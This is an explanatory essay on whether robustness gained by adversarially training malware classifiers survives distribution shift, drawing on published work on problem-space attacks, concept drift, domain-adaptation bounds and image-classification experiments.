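# Why adversarial robustness learned on one set of malware may not carry over to shifted data

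## What do robustness and distribution shift mean for a malware classifier?

A malware classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to tell harmful programs from harmless ones. Antivirus products use signatures to match files against known threats, and classifiers for the harder task of catching malware that nobody has catalogued yet.

A malware classifier can fail after training in two ways. An attacker can deliberately alter a piece of malware until the classifier labels it harmless. The software in circulation can also change, without anyone targeting the classifier, until it no longer resembles the training examples. The standard defence against deliberate alteration is to train the classifier on altered inputs, but that defence may not still work once the software in circulation has changed.

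### From program to verdict

A malware classifier works on a list of numbers, called features, that a fixed procedure computes from the program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write this procedure as a function φ, the feature mapping. φ maps an object z in the problem space (actual programs) to a vector x in the feature space (lists of numbers).

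The features come in several kinds. Static features describe the file without running it. The widely used EMBER format records such things as file size, header fields, imported libraries and text strings, and its latest version, which Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) introduced in *EMBER2024*, yields 2,568 numbers for each Windows program. Behavioural (or dynamic) features record what a program does when it runs. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android apps, uses 288 counts of system calls, the requests an app makes to the operating system, next to 166 static indicators such as the permissions an app asks for. A third approach converts the file's bytes into an image and hands it to a network built for photographs, as Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) do in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*

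The model computes a score from the file's features, and the detector flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by deciding what share of harmless files the detector may flag by mistake, which is called the false-positive rate. A detector can look much better or worse depending on this rate. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) repeats the original EMBER developers' claim that their model had a detection rate above 98.2% at a false-positive rate under 1%. With the limit at 0.1%, the same model detected just under 93%. Joyce and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.48% for a similar model on newer files at a 1% false-positive rate, and note that many real tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. On a network that sees 100,000 harmless files, a 1% rate means 1,000 false alarms.

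The clean detection rate is the share of unaltered malware that a detector flags at its chosen threshold. It means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every file would score 100%.

### Attacks on the numbers and attacks on the program

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong. How worrying an attack is depends on the assumptions made about the attacker, which are called the threat model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most submit files and read the results.

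The threat model also includes a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For photographs, this is usually a small limit on the change to each pixel. Malware has no equally natural unit for measuring changes. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* allows an attack to change up to nine static features, while *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) limits the edit distance between the original and altered programs.

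These two budgets apply to different kinds of attack. A feature-space attack edits the numbers given to the classifier, whether or not a working program could produce them. A problem-space attack edits the program itself and keeps it working. For example, Salman and colleagues describe replacing an instruction that adds 16 to a register with one that subtracts −16. The program behaves as before, but its bytes change, and its features may change too.

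Getting from one space to the other is hard. An attacker who has found a feature vector that fools the model still needs a program with those features, and the feature mapping generally does not run backwards. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real attack:

- the attacker must have the program edits available (adding code is often possible where removing it is not);
- the edited program must keep its function;
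- it must look plausible to a human who inspects it;
- the edits must survive cleaning steps such as the removal of dead code.

Code inserted to raise one feature usually changes others too, some in ways that make detection more likely. Such attacks are still practical. On a collection of 170,000 Android apps, the same researchers generated working variants that evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes.

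So a result in feature space can be wrong in either direction. It may count attacks as successful even though no working program could have the altered features. It may also miss real attacks, because an edit that is easy for a malware author can change the features far more than the researcher allowed.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered to cause the largest loss within the perturbation budget. (The loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a min-max problem:

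$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's adjustable parameters and L the loss. The attack finds the change δ in the permitted set S that gives the highest loss, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss after that change. Training chooses θ to make $L_{\text{adv}}$ as small as possible on average over D, the distribution the inputs come from.

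Nobody can check every permitted change, so training needs a good approximate attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the permitted set around the input. It computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the loss, and moves every number a small step in the direction that increases it. If the result is outside the permitted set, PGD moves it to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the process from the new point, typically between five and a few dozen times.

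Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Even without a shift in the data, their best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks. Robustness may therefore already be modest before any of it is lost on new data.

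Two things in the formula come from outside the model, the distribution D and the permitted set S. A low value is good news about inputs drawn from D and altered within S. It implies nothing, by itself, about inputs drawn from somewhere else. (In practice the trainer does not even have D, only a finite sample from it.)

### Three ways the data can change

The source domain is the labelled, usually older data on which developers train a classifier and its defence. The target domain is the data the classifier then has to work on, which comes from a different distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift, using X for the features and Y for the label (harmful or harmless). *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives a malware example of each.

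Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). For example, after a major update to Android's libraries, some calls to the operating system become more common and others fall out of use. Harmless and harmful apps may both look different, but an app with a given set of features is still as likely to be harmful as it was before.

The class balance, P(Y), can shift as malware becomes more or less common. If nothing else changes, the detection rate and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold stay the same, but other metrics change, such as precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For example, if a detector catches 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, nearly all its alarms are correct on a test set that is half malware. On a set of 10,000 files of which 100 are malware, it raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

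The probability of a label given the features, P(Y|X), can also change. This can happen when a new malware family has the same features as harmless apps. Suppose a classifier reads only the permissions an app requests, and a new strain of spyware requests exactly the same ones as a messaging app. A feature vector that used to belong only to harmless apps now belongs to spyware too, and no classifier that uses only these features can separate them.

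Researchers disagree about which kind of shift malware undergoes. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that drift in malware affects only the distribution of the inputs, while *ADAPT* (2025) holds that the evolving behaviour of malware mainly changes the relation between features and labels. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the features used. If features captured everything relevant about a program, the same features would get nearly the same label in any year, because spyware would still be spyware. Real features leave information out, so two programs with different purposes can have the same feature vector. The same new malware family may therefore change the distribution of inputs for one detector and the relation between features and labels for another. Barbero and colleagues concede that in practice it is extremely difficult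 to determine how much error each kind of shift causes.

Barbero and colleagues note that security researchers call all three kinds of shift "concept drift", and they use the term that way themselves. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) also defines it broadly enough to cover any change in the data's statistical properties over time. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for a change in what counts as malware. The least confusing convention is to use "distribution shift" for any difference between source and target data, and "concept drift" for a shift that builds up over time as malware and harmless software change.

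Drift and attack are also harder to tell apart in malware than in photographs. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their work to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and revise the code until nothing detects it. Many such revisions together produce drift. An experiment therefore needs to separate change already present in the target data from change that an attacker makes to a particular file to fool a detector.

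### What a fall in robustness looks like

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker alters them. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. The difference in denominators becomes important after a shift, because attack success rate leaves out the inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

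If the attack leaves existing errors unchanged, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For example, a detector with 95% accuracy on source data and an attack success rate of 20% has a robust accuracy of 76%. If its ordinary accuracy drops to 75% on target data while the attack success rate stays at 20%, its robust accuracy falls to 60%. This 16-point drop is due entirely to the lower ordinary accuracy.

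Lost accuracy of this kind is well documented. Joyce and colleagues found that their classifier remained accurate on files from the twelve weeks after its training period but did worse on the 75 families in those files that were absent from its training data. These were clean files, with no attacker involved. A rise in the attack success rate against an ordinary, undefended model would show that the model had also become easier to fool. Neither finding is enough to show that a defence has lost its effect, which requires comparing a defended model with an undefended one on both source and target data to see whether the gap between them has shrunk.

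The word "transfer" is also ambiguous. Robustness transfer means that robustness a model learned on source data persists on target data. Attack transferability means that adversarial examples an attacker built against one model also work against another. A defender wants robustness to transfer but doesn't want attacks to. Salman and colleagues studied attack transferability by altering programs to evade one detector and trying them on two others of different design. The altered programs generally did poorly against the other two, whereas adversarial images usually transfer well between models. This result compares different detectors on the same files, so it leaves open how well one detector's defence works on newer files. Some experiments involve both ideas. For example, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* builds attacks on a simple stand-in model, applies them to other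 classifiers and measures how the results change as the test data get newer.

### The claim in two strengths

Li and colleagues write that, for malware, robustness learned on the source domain "may not transfer to the target". This could mean two quite different things.

The weak form of the claim is that robustness learned on the source data may fall after a shift. One clear case is enough to establish this, so the interesting questions are how far robustness falls, how often, and under which shifts. The strong form is that adversarial training on the source data does not help at all on the target data.

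Suppose an attack succeeds against an undefended detector 90% of the time on both source and target data. Against an adversarially trained detector, it succeeds 20% of the time on source data and 50% on target data. The weak form of the claim, that robustness falls under shift, is then true. The strong form, that robustness disappears, is false because the training still stops many attacks that would otherwise succeed. It would be true only if the attack succeeded against the trained detector about 90% of the time on target data. A fair test compares two detectors that were built without any target data and differ only in adversarial training. It runs the same attack on the same target files against both, at the same false-positive rate.

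## Why would robustness depend on the training data?

Adversarial training lowers a detector's adversarial risk on the source data, which is its average loss under attack. Once the detector is in use, its robustness depends on its adversarial risk on the target data, and nothing in the training ensures that this risk also falls.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* that even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would guarantee robustness only at the training points, because adversarial training runs its attack only at those points.

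A detector divides the feature space along a decision boundary, where its score equals the threshold. Adversarial training moves this boundary away from source files until no permitted change can carry them across it. The training does not limit how close the boundary can be to shifted files in regions with no source files.

### Two detectors with the same source results

For example, a detector might read two features, x₁ and x₂, and flag a file if the file's score is above 0. The score could be x₁ + x₂ (rule A) or x₁ alone (rule B). An attacker can lower each feature by up to 1.

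Suppose the source malware is at (1.5, 2). Rule A gives it a score of 3.5, which the best attack lowers by 2, to 1.5. Rule B gives it a score of 1.5, which the best attack lowers to 0.5. Both rules still flag the file after the attack, so on source malware both have a perfect clean detection rate and an attack success rate of zero.

Suppose newer malware sits at (1.5, 0). It still has the first feature but has lost the second. Without an attack, both rules score it 1.5 and catch it. Under attack, rule A's score drops to −0.5 and the malware gets through. Rule B's score is 0.5, as before.

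| Rule and malware | Score before attack | Score after attack | Reduction per feature needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, source (1.5, 2) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| B, source (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A, target (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| B, target (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Counting successes and failures on the source malware cannot distinguish the two rules. A developer who also looked at the scores would probably choose rule A, the wrong one, because it leaves a larger margin after the attack. Rule A also has the lower training loss. With the common logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), its adversarial loss on the source malware is 0.20, compared with 0.47 for rule B.

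Clean tests on the newer malware don't distinguish the two rules either, because both give it the same score. Only an attack on target files reveals the difference.

The example proves that robustness on the source data can disappear after a shift without any loss of clean detection. It doesn't show how often this happens, and a shift can also increase robustness. If the newer malware were at (1.5, 3), rule A would still detect it after the attack, with a margin of 2.5.

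### Separating lost accuracy from lost robustness

Most real shifts also reduce clean detection, so that loss has to be separated from any loss of robustness. For example, suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 malware samples from each domain. On source data, it catches 950 samples before an attack and 760 after. On target data, it catches only 700 before an attack. The table shows two possible results of attacking those 700.

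| Test set | Caught before attack | Caught after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 950 | 760 | 20% |
| Target, only accuracy lost | 700 | 560 | 20% |
| Target, robustness lost as well | 700 | 280 | 60% |

If 560 survive, the share of malware caught under attack falls from 76% to 56%, entirely because of lost accuracy. If only 280 survive, the share falls to 28%. Lost accuracy then accounts for 20 points of the 48-point drop, and the higher attack success rate accounts for the other 28.

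*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives a general inequality with the same two parts. The sum of the errors on clean and attacked target data is at most the rate at which the attack changes the model's verdict, plus twice the clean error. With 560 survivors, the detector misses 300 files before the attack and 440 after it, or 740 in total. The attack changed 140 verdicts, and 140 plus twice 300 is also 740.

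Huang and colleagues warn that the two parts can conflict when the target data have no labels. A developer can make a detector's verdicts agree before and after an attack without making them correct. For example, the detector may call a piece of malware harmless both times.

The attack success rate can mislead after a shift because the files in its denominator change. Files that scored just above the threshold are the easiest to push below it. If the shift drops many of them below the threshold before any attack, they leave the calculation, and the rate can fall even though no file has become harder to attack. Experimenters should therefore report how many files are detected before the attack and how many after it.

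Even a gap between 60% and 20% doesn't show whether the adversarial training still helps, because an undefended detector might do even worse on the same target files.

### Smaller margins on new data

The simplest reason attacks would succeed more often on new files is that those files lie closer to the decision boundary than the old ones did, as the newer malware does under rule A.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers. They measured how far each test image was from the training data by averaging its distances to the nearest training images. They compared features computed by a neural network, since distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to similarity. On CIFAR-10 photographs, an adversarially trained network gradually lost its robustness as this distance grew. They estimated that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images lie in "blind spots", where the training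 data are too sparse to make the network robust. These images come from the same source as the training images, so the problem exists even without a shift, and a shift moves more inputs into the sparse regions.

This is only a correlation, and unusual images might be hard to protect for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues therefore also altered images deliberately. They slightly changed the contrast and background brightness of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel value x with αx + β, where α is close to 1 and β close to 0. People could still read the digits easily, and the adversarially trained model classified them almost as accurately as before. But a standard attack now found small changes that fooled it. Robustness fell with little loss of clean accuracy, as in rule A.

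Multiplying every pixel by 0.8 also shrinks the difference between any two images by a fifth, while the attacker's budget, measured in pixel values, stays the same. Even an ideal classifier would therefore have less room for error on the altered digits. Part of the fall may come from the images being harder to defend, rather than from the defence failing to carry over.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, studied how much harder a dataset can become to defend when it is altered. They trained and tested each model on the same altered data, so their results don't measure transfer. In one theoretical example, an input has d features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its label depends on whether the first feature exceeds one half. The best classifier makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker who may change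 every feature by ε can fool it on a fraction 2ε of inputs.

They then rearrange the data so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the features exceeds d/2. The best classifier still makes no errors on clean data, but the attacker now succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − 1/(4dε²) of inputs. With 2,568 features, the number in the latest EMBER format, and ε = 0.1, the attack success rate rises from 20% to over 99%. This is because the sum is typically about 15 away from d/2, and the attacker can move it by 257. Real malware features are far from evenly spread, so these percentages don't predict how a real detector would perform. But the arithmetic shows why a rule that adds up many small signals is easy to attack if the attacker can change all of them.

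A similar gap appears in real images. One method for training provably robust networks left up to 37.7% of ordinary handwritten digits open to attack. When Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel of the same digits to black or white, leaving the task unchanged, the figure was 3%.

A detector can be less robust on target data because that data is harder to defend, even if no robustness was lost in transfer. If a detector stops 80% of attacks on source data and 50% on target data, and one trained adversarially on the target data could also stop only 50%, the 30-point fall is due to the harder target. A complete experiment would include the target-trained detector for comparison, although defenders often lack the labelled data to train one.

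### Signals peculiar to the source

Rule A failed because it relied on a feature that the newer malware lacked. A feature is called spurious if it goes together with the label in the training data but has no bearing on what makes a file harmful, and core if it does determine the label. Any classifier may learn spurious features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can encourage classifiers to rely on spurious features.

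Their analysis uses linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The inputs and the noise follow normal distributions, and the attacker wants to make the squared error as large as possible. They prove that the adversarial loss equals

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2$$

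Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, ε is the attacker's budget and $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ measures the size of the weights. The product $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. As the budget grows, training produces smaller weights, which reduce the attacker's effect on the prediction but increase the ordinary error. The right measure of size depends on how the budget limits the attacker's changes.

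If the attacker has one total budget to divide among all the features (the ℓ₁ norm), the most damaging attack puts all of it into the feature with the largest weight. The best protection is therefore to spread the weight evenly over as many features as possible, including spurious ones. In simulations with large budgets, Moayeri and colleagues found that the spurious features' share of the squared weight settled at their share of all features. With two core features and three spurious ones, that share is 60%, although an ordinary model with enough data would put no weight on the spurious features. Limiting the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs (the ℓ₂ norm) has a similar effect.

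If the attacker may instead change every feature by up to ε (the ℓ∞ norm), the effect on the score depends on the sum of all the weights. Each additional feature used gives the attacker another one to change, so a spurious feature is worth using only if its values are large compared with those of the core features. Rules A and B face this kind of attacker. In the source malware, the first feature has a value of 1.5 and the second has a value of 2, so the second feature adds more to the score than the attacker can take away.

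*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* limits the number of features an attack can change, which is closer to limiting the total change than to limiting the change to each feature separately. If the linear analysis carries over, adversarial training against such attacks would tend to increase reliance on spurious features. This is an extrapolation, because Moayeri and colleagues tested only simulated data and images.

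Their image experiments compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on two kinds of shift. ImageNet-C blurs or distorts the whole picture, which leaves the usual links between objects and backgrounds in place. ObjectNet shows household objects in unfamiliar settings and positions, which breaks those links. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, so the experiments measured the share of its original accuracy that each network kept. The adversarially trained networks kept about as much as the ordinary ones on ImageNet-C but less on ObjectNet.

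A further test placed objects on random backgrounds instead of ones typical of their class. A network trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. Nine of the ten ℓ₂-trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did.

All of these tests use unattacked images, so they are evidence that adversarial training can make a model lose more accuracy after a shift, but they leave open whether it also loses more robustness. Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. They tinted CIFAR-10 photographs so that half the classes were mostly reddish and the other half mostly greenish, trained ordinary networks on them, and kept the tint in the test images. The more reliably the tint indicated which half a photograph's class belonged to, the better the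 networks did under attack, and this gain was up to four times the gain on clean images.

So a spurious feature can make a model more robust as long as the feature still predicts the label. Robustness measured on source data includes this benefit. The networks would presumably lose it if the link between tint and class broke, although Moayeri and colleagues did not attack them under that condition.

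Malware data contain many signals of this kind. Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, give the example of app markets. If much of the malware in a training set comes from Chinese markets, a detector may learn to treat traces of those markets as signs of malware. They consider such features useful to attackers, who can change them without altering the part of the app that does the harm.

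Spurious features made Moayeri's networks more robust but, on Bostani's account, make Android detectors less so. I think most of this apparent conflict disappears when we account for the effort an attack requires.

Features that are easy to change, such as a market tag that can be removed with one edit, are a weakness from the start. Features that are too hard for the attacker to change protect the detector on source data, but only until the malware population changes. For example, traces of a particular build tool might be harder to remove, but they would stop protecting the detector once malware authors moved to another tool.

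### Thresholds set on old harmless files

Robustness can also fall when the malware hasn't changed, because an operator chooses the threshold from the scores of harmless files, and harmless software changes too. This argument is a deduction from how thresholds work, with no experiment behind it.

Rule B scores a file by x₁ alone. Suppose its threshold was 0, and 1% of the old harmless files scored above that. Newer harmless programs use more of whatever x₁ measures, and 1% of them now score above 0.6. The old threshold would therefore flag more than 1% of them, so the operator raises it to 0.6 to bring the false-positive rate back down. Malware that scores 1.5 is still detected, but if an attack lowers its score to 0.5, the rule now misses it, although it would have caught it at the old threshold.

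The attack success rate on this malware has gone from zero to 100%, even though the malware, the attack and the detector's weights have not changed. If the operator had left the threshold alone, the detector would still have withstood the attack, but with more false alarms. A test that keeps the old threshold and reports only detection rates would not show those extra false alarms, so a fair comparison fixes the false-positive rate on the target data.

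### A guarantee for clean data

Learning theory offers bounds on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. The best known comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), and it concerns clean data only. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, restate it as

$$L(h; D_T) \;\le\; L(h; D_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \gamma(D_S, D_T)$$

Here h is a classifier from some class H, such as all neural networks of a given design, and L is its error rate.

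The term $d_{H\Delta H}$ is the domain divergence. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2, and computing it requires no labels.

The last term, γ, is the ideal joint loss, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when new malware has the same features as old harmless files, as with the spyware that requests a messaging app's permissions. Computing γ requires target labels.

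The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves the ideal joint loss.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree, plus half the divergence.
3. The share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

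The bound is the sum of these terms. In the earlier malware example, if rules A and B make up the whole class H, every term is zero because both rules catch all the malware in both domains and never disagree. The bound then correctly guarantees zero target error.

### The guarantee with an attacker

Wang and colleagues extend the bound to attacked target data, as the basis for a training method that uses unlabelled target files. Their Theorem 3.1 holds with high probability for every classifier in H:

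$$L_{\text{adv}}(h; D_T) \;\le\; L(h; Z_S) + \sup_{\tilde Z_T}\left[\, d_{H\Delta H}(X_S, \tilde X_T) + 2\,\gamma(Z_S, \tilde Z_T)\right] + g_n$$

The left side is the error rate on target data after the strongest permitted attack. The terms on the right are as follows.

- **Source loss**, $L(h; Z_S)$, is the classifier's error rate on the labelled source sample $Z_S$, without an attack.
- **Worst-case divergence**, $d_{H\Delta H}(X_S, \tilde X_T)$, compares clean source inputs with altered target inputs.
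- **Worst-case joint loss**, $\gamma(Z_S, \tilde Z_T)$, is the lowest total error of any one classifier on the clean source sample and the altered target sample.
- **The generalisation gap**, $g_n$, allows for the use of n examples from each domain in place of the full distributions. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ and is larger for more flexible classes of classifier.

The symbol "sup" means that the bound uses whichever permitted alteration of the target files makes the bracketed sum largest.

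Only the source loss depends on the particular classifier h, and it is a clean loss. Two detectors with the same clean source error therefore get the same bound, even if only one was adversarially trained. Replacing the clean source loss with the loss under attack would keep the bound valid but could only loosen it, because an attacker who can leave a file unchanged never reduces the error.

Rules A and B show that the bound can then fail to separate a good rule from a bad one. An attacker can move the target malware from (1.5, 0) to (0.5, −1), where rule A calls it harmless and rule B flags it. The rules always agree on the source malware and always disagree on the attacked target malware, so the divergence is 2, its maximum. The joint loss is zero because rule B is right everywhere. Leaving aside the generalisation gap, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 200%, which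 is true of any rule.

The proof in Wang and colleagues' appendix includes, as an intermediate step, a tighter bound that halves the divergence and counts the joint loss only once. This lowers the figure to 100%, which is exact for rule A, since it misses all the attacked malware, but 100 percentage points too high for rule B, which misses none.

The theorem gives an upper bound on how bad the result can be, and the result can still be good when that bound is high, as rule B shows. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that adversarial training on source data will help on target data, or that it won't.

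### A guarantee that includes source robustness

A different bound does give source robustness a role. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, wanted to know when robustness learned on computer-generated images would carry over to real ones. They measure robustness as a distance. For each input, they take the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, and they average this over the distribution:

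$$\text{Rob}_d(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x', x)\right]$$

The last column of the first table gives average robustness on malware, where an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero. Rule A averages 1.75 on the source data and 0.75 on the target data, while rule B averages 1.5 on both.

They measure the shift with the conditional Wasserstein distance, written cwd. One can think of each distribution as a pile of earth. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. "Conditional" means that malware may only turn into malware and harmless files into harmless files. If both domains have the same proportion of each class, then for any classifier

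$$\left|\text{Rob}_d(h, D_S) - \text{Rob}_d(h, D_T)\right| \;\le\; \text{cwd}_d(D_S, D_T)$$

The proof pairs each target file with a source file of the same class so that the average distance between paired files is as small as possible. An attacker can fool the classifier on a target file by changing it into its paired source file and then making the smallest change that fools the classifier there. The smallest change that fools the classifier on the target file is therefore no larger than these two changes combined. Averaging over all pairs, then repeating the argument with source and target swapped, shows that source and target robustness differ by at most the average distance between paired files.

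Here each extra unit of source robustness raises the guaranteed target robustness by one unit. If source malware is on average three budgets away from evading the detector and the shift is half a budget, target malware is on average at least two and a half budgets away.

Sehwag and colleagues also prove that no better bound of this form can hold for every classifier and shift. For any classifier, they construct a shift that moves each input straight towards its nearest error, so the robustness lost equals the distance moved. There is no reason to expect most shifts to take that direction. In the example, the malware moves a distance of 2 (the second feature drops from 2 to 0), so the lower bound for rule A's robustness on the target is 1.75 − 2 = −0.25, which guarantees nothing. Rule A's actual robustness there is 0.75, and rule B loses none. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some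 training method reliably does much better than the worst case.

### When the bounds are too loose to use

The Wasserstein bound becomes useless once the shift is larger than the source robustness. Even when the shift is small, the bound can be hard to interpret, because it applies to the average distance from evasion and an operator cares about how many attacks succeed. If malware is on average two budgets away from evasion, every file might be at that distance and therefore safe, or half the files might be four budgets away while the other half already go undetected.

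The conditional Wasserstein distance is also generally hard to compute from samples, Sehwag and colleagues say, so they use a substitute called ARC. It measures how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart while an attacker alters the inputs, added up over all sizes of the attacker's budget. They prove that the distance is at least four times ARC, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on the distance, not a lower one. ARC can still be useful for ranking shifts. Among seven image generators, training data from the one with the lowest ARC (0.06) gave 53.1% robust accuracy on real images, and data from the one with the highest (1.55) gave 32.4%.

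The same experiments illustrate why divergence can be a poor measure of how useful generated data is. An ordinary network could tell real images from the best generator's images with 98.3% accuracy, and from the worst generator's with 99.9%. If H is rich enough to contain such a network, half the divergence is at least twice the network's accuracy minus one, or about 0.97 for the best generator and 0.998 for the worst. A bound that starts from those values allows an error rate of nearly 100% in both cases, although one set of images was far more useful than the other.

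The same problem is likely to affect detectors that use thousands of features. Old and new programs differ in build dates, library versions and the names of the functions they call, and a flexible classifier could probably use these details to separate them almost perfectly. The divergence would then be close to its maximum whether or not the shift affected robustness. Removing build dates from the feature list could lower the divergence even though the programs stayed the same.

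The Wasserstein bound avoids this difficulty because two distributions can be easy to tell apart and still be close in distance. But the bound needs a measure of distance that matches what the attacker can do, and malware has no natural one. A small change in a feature vector may be hard for an attacker to make, and a single edit to the program can change the vector a lot.

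## Does robustness carry over to shifted data in image classification?

In image classification, some of the robustness learned on source data usually carries over to target data. The loss of robustness can be large, and on one dataset it was nearly total. But adversarially trained networks generally resist attacks on shifted images far better than undefended networks do.

Image researchers have trained networks on source data alone to resist attacks, then attacked them on target data. Malware research lacks this test. It is easier to run on images because an image with altered pixels is still an image, and researchers agree on how to set the perturbation budget. They also have datasets that show the same kinds of object in several styles, such as PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The main tests date from 2022 to 2024.

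### Attacking a domain left out of training

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, came closest to a fair test. They trained networks on several domains of a dataset and attacked them on a domain left out of training. They also chose the best model using only images from the training domains. Some networks trained on clean images only, and others on clean and attacked images weighted equally. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255, less than 1% of its range.

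The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks before and after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attack success rates follow from the accuracies.

| Dataset | Source accuracy, clean → attacked | Target accuracy, clean → attacked | Attack success rate, source → target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 76.0% | 75.3% → 56.7% | 18% → 25% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.3% | 52.2% → 34.0% | 27% → 35% |
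| VLCS | 79.7% → 58.8% | 69.2% → 47.1% | 26% → 32% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% → 52.9% | 27.5% → 4.0% | 26% → 86% |

Under the same attack, the undefended networks correctly classified at most 1.6% of source images and 0.3% of target images. So on the first three datasets, the weak form of the claim is true because robustness falls after the shift, but the strong form is clearly false because the defence still stops about two thirds or more of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

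Robustness barely carried over on TerraIncognita, a dataset of photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites. Adversarial training raised target accuracy under attack from zero to only 4%, and it lowered clean target accuracy from 44.1% to 27.5%. An average over datasets can hide a result like this. One possible reason for the result is that each camera always photographs the same scenery, so a network can learn to associate animals with backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training can strengthen this association, but the explanation is a guess.

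Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its prediction. TRADES made the networks more robust on both the source and target data of all four datasets, but the gain did not always carry over in full. On TerraIncognita, robust accuracy rose by 5.8 points on the source data and 1.5 points on the target data.

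Their conclusion also covers certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no permitted change to an image alters the classifier's answer. They obtained it by randomised smoothing, in which the classifier returns the answer the network gives most often when random noise is added to the image. These guarantees carried over too, both for pixel changes and for deformations such as rotation and scaling.

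Alhamoud and colleagues found that the visual similarity between two domains was a poor predictor of how much robustness carried over from one to the other. They measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images after a standard network has converted them to features.

### Learning from unlabelled target images

Wang and colleagues' results are less favourable. They tested DART on 46 pairs of source and target domains and report that networks trained adversarially on source data alone did worse than most of the alternatives, "indicating that robustness does not transfer well due to the distribution shift". Most of those alternatives were also trained on unlabelled images from the target domain.

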